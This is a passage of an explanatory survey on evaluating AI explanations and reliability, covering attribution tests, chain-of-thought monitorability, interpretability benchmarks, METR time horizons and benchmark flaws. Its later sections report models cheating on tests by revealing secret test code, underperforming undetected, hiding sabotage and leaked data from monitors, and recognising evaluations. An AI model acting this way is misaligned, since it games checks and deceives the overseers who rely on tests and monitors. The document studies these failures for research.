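Software usually can't remove an input from a model that expects one, so it puts another value in its place. In the table below, the first pair of columns uses normal values as replacements for all three inputs. The second pair replaces a deleted blood pressure with zero instead. We assume that the model gives a risk of 0.7 to a patient with no fever and a blood pressure of zero.

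| Order of deletion | Risk, normal values | Average | Risk, blood pressure set to zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, blood pressure, cough | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Fever, cough, blood pressure | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.48 |

The correct order scores higher when the replacement is a normal value, but zero favours the order that puts the irrelevant cough above blood pressure. No living patient has a blood pressure of zero, so the model's output for that input isn't useful. Blacked-out pixels and sentences with missing words can cause the same problem. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the choice of replacement.

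One remedy, Remove and Retrain (Sara Hooker and colleagues, 2019), retrains the model on data with the inputs removed, so that such cases are no longer unfamiliar. But this tests the retrained model rather than the one the hospital is using.

Tests also differ in what they require of an explanation. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the inputs that an explanation selects are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those inputs remain. Suppose another model gives a risk of 0.8 if a patient has either symptom, and this patient has both. An explanation that selects only the fever gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because fever alone keeps the risk at 0.8, but the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because the risk is still 0.8 without the fever. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines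 criteria that rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Other tests, and the toolkits

Stability tests change an input slightly and check that the explanation changes only slightly. They catch methods whose explanations vary because of random sampling. However, an explanation that never changes would also pass, and a faithful explanation should change sharply if the model's output does.

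Randomisation checks test whether explanations depend on what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the explanations before and after. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, still highlighted much the same pixels. Those highlights can't have depended much on training, and probably traced the edges in the image. Passing this check shows only that a method responds to the weights.

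A synthetic task allows a stronger test because the researcher knows which features determine the outcome. She might simulate patients whose risk depends only on temperature and blood pressure, train a model on them, and penalize any explanation that says the model relies on cough. But the model may not have learned her rule. If cough usually accompanies fever in her data, the model may use cough, and she would then penalize an explanation for accurately reporting it.

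Two toolkits package many of these tests. Quantus (Anna Hedström and colleagues, 2022) is a library of metrics that includes faithfulness, robustness and randomisation tests. Its Faithfulness Estimate alters features and measures the correlation between their attributions and the resulting changes in the prediction, from −1 to 1. In the sepsis example, the attributions are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and deleting each input alone lowers the predicted risk by 0.6, 0.5 and 0, so the score is almost 1. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies this metric to classifiers. OpenXAI (Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) adds datasets, trained models, a generator of synthetic data and public leaderboards. Both toolkits make results easier to reproduce, but users still have to choose the metric and the replacement values for altered features.

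### How much the methods disagree

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter on transactions that analysts reviewed, with six features in each explanation. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of an input. Its explanations shared 41.0% of their features with SHAP's and 23.5% with TreeInterpreter's. An analyst who relied on LIME would have seen the same feature in 89.7% of explanations.

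Explanation methods also disagree on text. In a 13-token example from *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), no two methods chose the same four most important tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one method's top four. For images, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad. Some of this difference probably arises because LIME and SHAP ranked whole regions of the image, while the other two methods ranked single pixels.

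Studies also differ on which feature attribution methods agree with each other. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that SHAP and LIME agreed most on text and that pairs including integrated gradients agreed least, whereas earlier work had found more agreement among gradient methods. Faithfulness metrics don't resolve these disagreements, because the metrics also conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another, and it recommends reporting several metrics along with their disagreements.

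Some researchers attach uncertainty estimates to explanations, so that a doctor can see how much the 0.4 for fever might vary. Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026), in *Concerning Uncertainty*, reviewed 46 papers on such methods and found fragmented evaluation, little attention to users, and inconsistent reporting of calibration and stability. An uncertainty interval can show that a sampled SHAP value is imprecise, but not whether the Shapley value was the right definition of credit for the doctor's question.

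### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, appear to explain its answer. To test whether they are faithful, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge that. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

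In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions. Text hints changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. In these cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size made little difference to this rate.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young classified the same 10,276 cases using other methods. One method accepted any text that matched a list of phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 to assess whether the answer depended on the hint.

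| Hint | Acknowledged, pipeline | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |

A model might write that the professor favours C, claim to work the problem out independently, and arrive at C. The pipeline counts that as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge may not. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. With Sonnet as judge, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, well above Chen and colleagues' 39%, but Young's hints were more explicit and the model version may have changed. A fair comparison of two models therefore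 needs results from the same hints and the same judge.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it than one who also sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short text leaves out most of what happened inside the model, and an incomplete account need not be false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful. But if the hint is the one thing known to have changed the answer, an account that omits it is of little use to a reader who wants to know why the model answered C.

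In other experiments, researchers edit the reasoning itself. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the text it wrote. The results varied considerably by task.

### How far can anyone monitor the reasoning?

Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. A model's reasoning can omit a lot and still be monitorable, as long as an observer, usually a second model, can use it to infer a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding test.

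Whether a chain of thought reflects a model's reasoning depends partly on the task. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required a chain of thought. In the paper's own experiments on grade-school mathematics, models with swapped reasoning traces lost their accuracy only on large problems. A model can solve small problems without the text, so the text need not reflect how it solved them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring, one of which is that the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning.

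Training can damage monitorability even where that condition holds. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized models for expressing bad intentions in their reasoning, the models learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking text, so developers can't simply reward reasoning that looks honest. Accidentally letting the reasoning affect the grade can also damage monitorability, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards as another cause.

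When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage.

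OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives results without any such instruction. A monitor answered questions about Astra's behaviour after seeing only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score combined the share of real cases the monitor caught with the share of other cases it correctly cleared, so flagging everything would not earn a good score. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths but persisted in two environments, where a change the testers introduced shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

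Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this offers limited reassurance. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide essential reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down. But the system card cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of task Astra can handle without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried about Astra's looped Transformer, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. They were less concerned about how readable Astra's own reasoning is than about the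 precedent, because other companies might take the design further. OpenAI was "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but was still investigating what did.

### Mechanistic accounts

A mechanistic account describes what a model's internal components do, rather than relying on what the model writes. For example, one group of components might copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and another might suppress a competing name. Researchers test such an account by taking a component's activation from one prompt, inserting it while the model processes another, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

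The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding these components on four tasks and five models. One half of it concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. It measures how much of the model's performance $m$ survives when only the circuit works normally:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

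If the full model scores 0.9, the model with every component disrupted scores 0.1 and the circuit scores 0.7, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which connections they could switch off.

The other half of MIB tests how well methods find the part of a hidden state that holds a given variable, such as whether an addition carries a one. The best method on this task, distributed alignment search, learns the location using the researcher's description of the variable. It can therefore confirm a hypothesis about the model, but someone has to propose it first.

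Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove that limitation. They rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, where each direction ideally stands for one concept. In MIB, these directions were no better than the model's raw neurons for locating the variables.

SAEBench (Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested over 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including whether they separate concepts cleanly and help remove unwanted knowledge from a model. Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by proxies for these goals, chiefly how accurately they reconstruct the hidden state from a few directions. Autoencoders that did better on the proxies did not reliably do better on the goals themselves. The Matryoshka design, for instance, did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating concepts.

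Both benchmarks let researchers tell whether a new method is an improvement, but they don't yet show that anyone can faithfully explain how a large model reached a particular conclusion after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Judging an explanation by the forecasts it allows

Finale Doshi-Velez, Been Kim and others have proposed testing explanations of any kind by checking whether someone who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. If fever really raised a patient's sepsis score, a doctor who knows this should be able to predict that the score will fall when the fever does.

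Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, keep the forecast and drop the explanation. They train a copy of a reasoning model to read one run, consisting of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and predict two things:

- Rerun consistency is the chance that another run gives the same answer.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much less often the model gives its answer when one part of the prompt is missing.

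The correct values for training came from running the target model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version. If an answer appears in nine of ten runs with a piece of evidence and three of ten without it, the sensitivity to that evidence is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67.

The main target model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, working on mathematical problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. Levy and colleagues compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training, and with simple signals from the target model's final answer. The scores are Spearman correlations, where 1 means the forecasts rank the cases in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation.

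| | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| Attention to the prompt, or answer probability | 0.160 | 0.129 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated compute of the two larger models. Its lead on counterfactual sensitivity was small for OLMo but larger for a second target, Qwen3.5-2B. It clearly led on rerun consistency overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead on factual claims, and the forecaster scored only 0.140 on the mathematical problems.

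Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text carries information that ordinary reading misses. Their comparison supports this for rerun consistency, where removing the reasoning cut the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. For counterfactual sensitivity, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so most of that forecast evidently came from the prompt and the answer. The paper nonetheless describes the loss as substantial on both tasks.

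The forecaster also needed more training when the type of problem changed. When it was trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, its correlation for rerun consistency was between 0.005 and 0.242. Further training on the third raised this to between 0.193 and 0.539. A hospital could use such a forecaster to decide which answers need review if it had the model's weights and enough runs from its own task. A doctor still couldn't learn from the forecaster why an answer was unstable, because the forecaster is itself an unexplained network.

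### A faithful account of a wrong answer

Rerun consistency, like agreement among samples, can be perfect even when the answer is false. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is false. In Young's experiment, every hint pointed to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning faithful in 7,161 of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, and all of those answers were wrong, apart from any mistakes in the answer key.

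The explanation may still help a reader who can judge the reasons it gives. Anyone who reads that the model chose C because a professor did can discount the answer, and the pharmacist would recognise an adult dose in a child's prescription. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation of how much the reasoning helps a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with how strong the reader was and whether the reader could see the prompt. If the model faithfully reports that it took the dose from a reference table, and the table is out of date, the explanation won't reveal the error to a pharmacist who doesn't know the current dose.

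## What can behavioural tests establish about reliability?

Before a pharmacist relies on the model, someone who knows the correct doses can test it by giving it a few hundred prescriptions and counting its mistakes.

The count alone doesn't establish reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence about the exact configuration in use. If the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the dose database, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. The definition of failure also needs care. Pan and colleagues count an abstention as a success when the system abstains because it can't support an answer, but most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining.

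### What an average hides

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually the average success rate. Pan and colleagues call this average the least informative form of reliability evidence. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A always passes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of passing any task on any run.

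| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that at least one of five runs succeeds | 80% | 99.97% |
| Chance that all five runs succeed | 80% | 33% |

The 33% is $0.8^5$, which assumes the runs are independent. Researchers call success in at least one of $k$ runs pass@k, and success in all of them pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but an airline that has to handle the same request correctly every time needs pass^k.

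Agent B can be the better choice when its answers are easy to compare, because taking the majority of five runs raises its success rate to 94%, while agent A gains nothing from repetition. But people can learn which 20 tasks agent A fails and do those themselves. Voting also can't help once an agent has taken an action, such as issuing an airline refund.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

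### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper takes these dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics for them, each ranging from 0 to 1.

Consistency is about whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the formula is

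$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent passes task $t$. A task that it passes 80% of the time scores $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. A task that it always fails scores 1, the same as one it always passes, so a useless agent can be perfectly consistent. The number only means something beside the agent's accuracy.

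With few runs, the formula also tends to score an unstable agent too high. If the true success rate is 80%, all five runs will often succeed by luck, and the expected score over five runs is 0.49 instead of 0.36.

Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions and costs between runs. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the customer's identity and issues a refund, but on the next run checks the identity first. Both runs contain the same actions, so the metric for action types gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the metric for order gives 0.33. An auditor may care about this difference even though the customer gets the same refund.

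Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when its tools sometimes fail scores 0.75 (60/80). Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio separately for tool faults, harmless changes to data formats, and rewordings of the instructions.

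To measure predictability, they ask the agent how confident it is after each task, then calculate calibration, AUROC and the Brier score. Their overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. This score depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that states 95% confidence and succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.95, while an equally well-calibrated agent that states 50% confidence and succeeds half the time scores 0.75.

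Safety here has a narrow meaning: how often an agent breaks operational rules, and how badly. A language model judges each run and gives a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity. The score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but their safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits seven minor violations in 100 tasks gets a safety score of $1 - 0.07 \times 0.25 = 0.9825$. An agent with three minor violations and one of the worst kind gets the same score, so an assessor should look at the severe violations individually.

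Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for systems that act on the world or keep memories. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system over time.

### How current agents do

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. They used the GAIA benchmark, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service and has agents change bookings and issue refunds. Every agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the tools and data, and made tool calls fail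 with a probability of 0.2.

Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

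Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but the ability to tell successes from failures improved only on τ-bench, and on GAIA this ability got worse in some of the newest models. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results probably understate progress on consistency. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, but reasoning models don't, so they ran with their default settings. This gave many of the older models an advantage on repeated runs. The τ-bench results also rest on few tasks. If an agent passes 80% of 26 tasks, the margin of error for its success rate on similar tasks is about 15 percentage points, and repeating the same 26 tasks does little to reduce it.

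Reliability metrics remain useful even for highly capable agents, because the gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly closes slowly as capability improves. An agent that passes everything is consistent by definition, but if an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its failures are random, it has only a 77% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

### Time horizons

Average success also depends on how hard the tasks are, so METR expresses capability as a length of task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. (It has to estimate some of these times.) It then runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success:

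$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length for a human, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time (the 50% time horizon), and $k$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Neither horizon is the time a model can work unattended, and models usually finish tasks faster than people do.

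The gap between the two horizons is large. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

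Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than twice Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon is only about 1.4 times Opus 4.5's. The intervals overlap too much to establish that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over the longer run. A model still fails one in five tasks at the length of its 80% horizon, which is far too often for unsupervised work with patients or money.

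METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 that far gives about 20 seconds, but the suite has few tasks that short, and a few broken tasks could determine the result at 99% reliability. A time horizon therefore can't establish the reliability that a pharmacy needs.

The estimates are also noisy, especially for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long people would take on them. A test can set an upper limit only if the model fails some of the tasks, and Understanding AI reported that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

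The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

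### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June, METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

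The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under this rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, it is far ahead of both.

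How to count cheating depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, because a program that only passes the tests is useless to the company. For someone assessing whether the model could do dangerous work, that rule may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cases of cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem.

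METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

In November, METR released an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff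 found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Automatic scoring favours tasks with clear answers. METR found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about internal use to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Internal data are hard to interpret, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may define success differently. But they come from the setting that the benchmark is supposed to predict, so a large gap between the extrapolations and the internal data should make an employer cautious about using a time horizon to decide how much work to delegate.

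### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the pharmacy's tester runs 300 prescriptions and the model makes no mistakes. The failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

$$q_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails on 1% of prescriptions would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

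This makes it impractical to show very low failure rates by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without a failure to show. They also cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours without such an error.

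The bound also assumes the runs are independent. If the tester's 300 runs consist of five runs on each of 60 prescriptions, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prescription, she has only 60 independent results. The bound is then about 5%.

Failures can also cluster in use. Pan and colleagues analysed how often people or software took Waymo's test cars out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. After they allowed for the number of events varying more than it would if the events were independent, the standard error rose to 1.6 points and the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. They could calculate a rate only because the companies recorded their mileage. Reports of AI incidents rarely include an equivalent, such as the number of tasks the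 agents performed.

Using a second AI system to check the first raises the same issue. If two systems each miss 5% of errors independently, both will miss only 0.25% of them. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying the two rates can make the pair look much safer than it is.

Testers can find rare failures sooner by concentrating on difficult conditions, such as ambiguous instructions, corrupted memory or failing tools. This approach, which engineers call accelerated testing, is a good way to discover how a system fails and whether its safeguards work, but the failure rate it produces is not the rate in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary rate from these tests, the tester has to know how often each difficult condition occurs in ordinary use.

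### Flawed and leaked test items

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 than on the full set, and calibration was better for most agents. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks can't explain all of the agents' unreliability.

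OpenAI reported a similar problem in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks that developers had widely used to compare models. It audited the 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The share among the other tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones most likely to reveal errors. But errors in the hardest tasks matter most when leading models already pass nearly all the others, because the remaining differences between their scores may come mostly from faulty tests.

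The audit also found that the models had seen some of the problems during training, which is called contamination. A contaminated model can get a high score by remembering answers. The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the original programmer's solution, a model that remembers that solution passes, while a model that writes a different but equally correct one fails. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

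One remedy is to keep test items secret. METR has private tasks, and when it tests an open-source model on them, it looks for a provider that won't retain the data. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the tests. Cuadron and colleagues could check τ-bench only because its tasks were public. Another remedy is to write new items after a model's training and compare its scores on old and new items of equal difficulty. A much lower score on the new items suggests that the model memorised some of the old answers.

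Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variants of their tasks, for example by renaming data fields, reordering responses or changing the rate of tool faults. These variants can reveal memorisation and make looking up answers online less useful than it is with a fixed test. They still need checking, because an error in the generator would affect every item it produces.

### Models that recognise a test

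All of these methods assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the test. That assumption can fail, as it did when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their emissions only during them. A language model may recognise a test without such programming if the task is tidy and self-contained and has an obvious scoring rule.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, by asking models whether prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may do better. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but METR gave no rate to compare with these results.

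A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if it does behave differently, more tests of the same kind won't help much. Suppose a model passes all 300 tests, but recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of the runs are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the 300 passes set no bound. The tester usually doesn't know which of these cases applies.

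METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. If future models showed far fewer such faults, METR might worry more, because the models might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a model that cheats openly on coding tasks could still hide something it has stronger reasons to conceal. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could underperform without being detected when told to do so.

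Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building it from real requests and removing obvious signs of an exercise, such as placeholder names. Developers can also keep monitoring the model after release, when its actions have real effects. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent check that the agent can't disable and that reviews each action before it takes effect, so that monitoring can prevent damage as well as record it. METR credits OpenAI with extensive monitoring of internal use and with not training against the model's chain of thought. But METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't establish whether later models have merely become better at evading the monitors. It argues that establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

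## How do latent-space methods detect errors?

An assessor with white-box access can also look for signs of error in the hidden states that produce each answer. If the signs exist, software could warn the pharmacist about a wrong dose while the model is still writing it, without drawing extra samples.

### What hidden states might add

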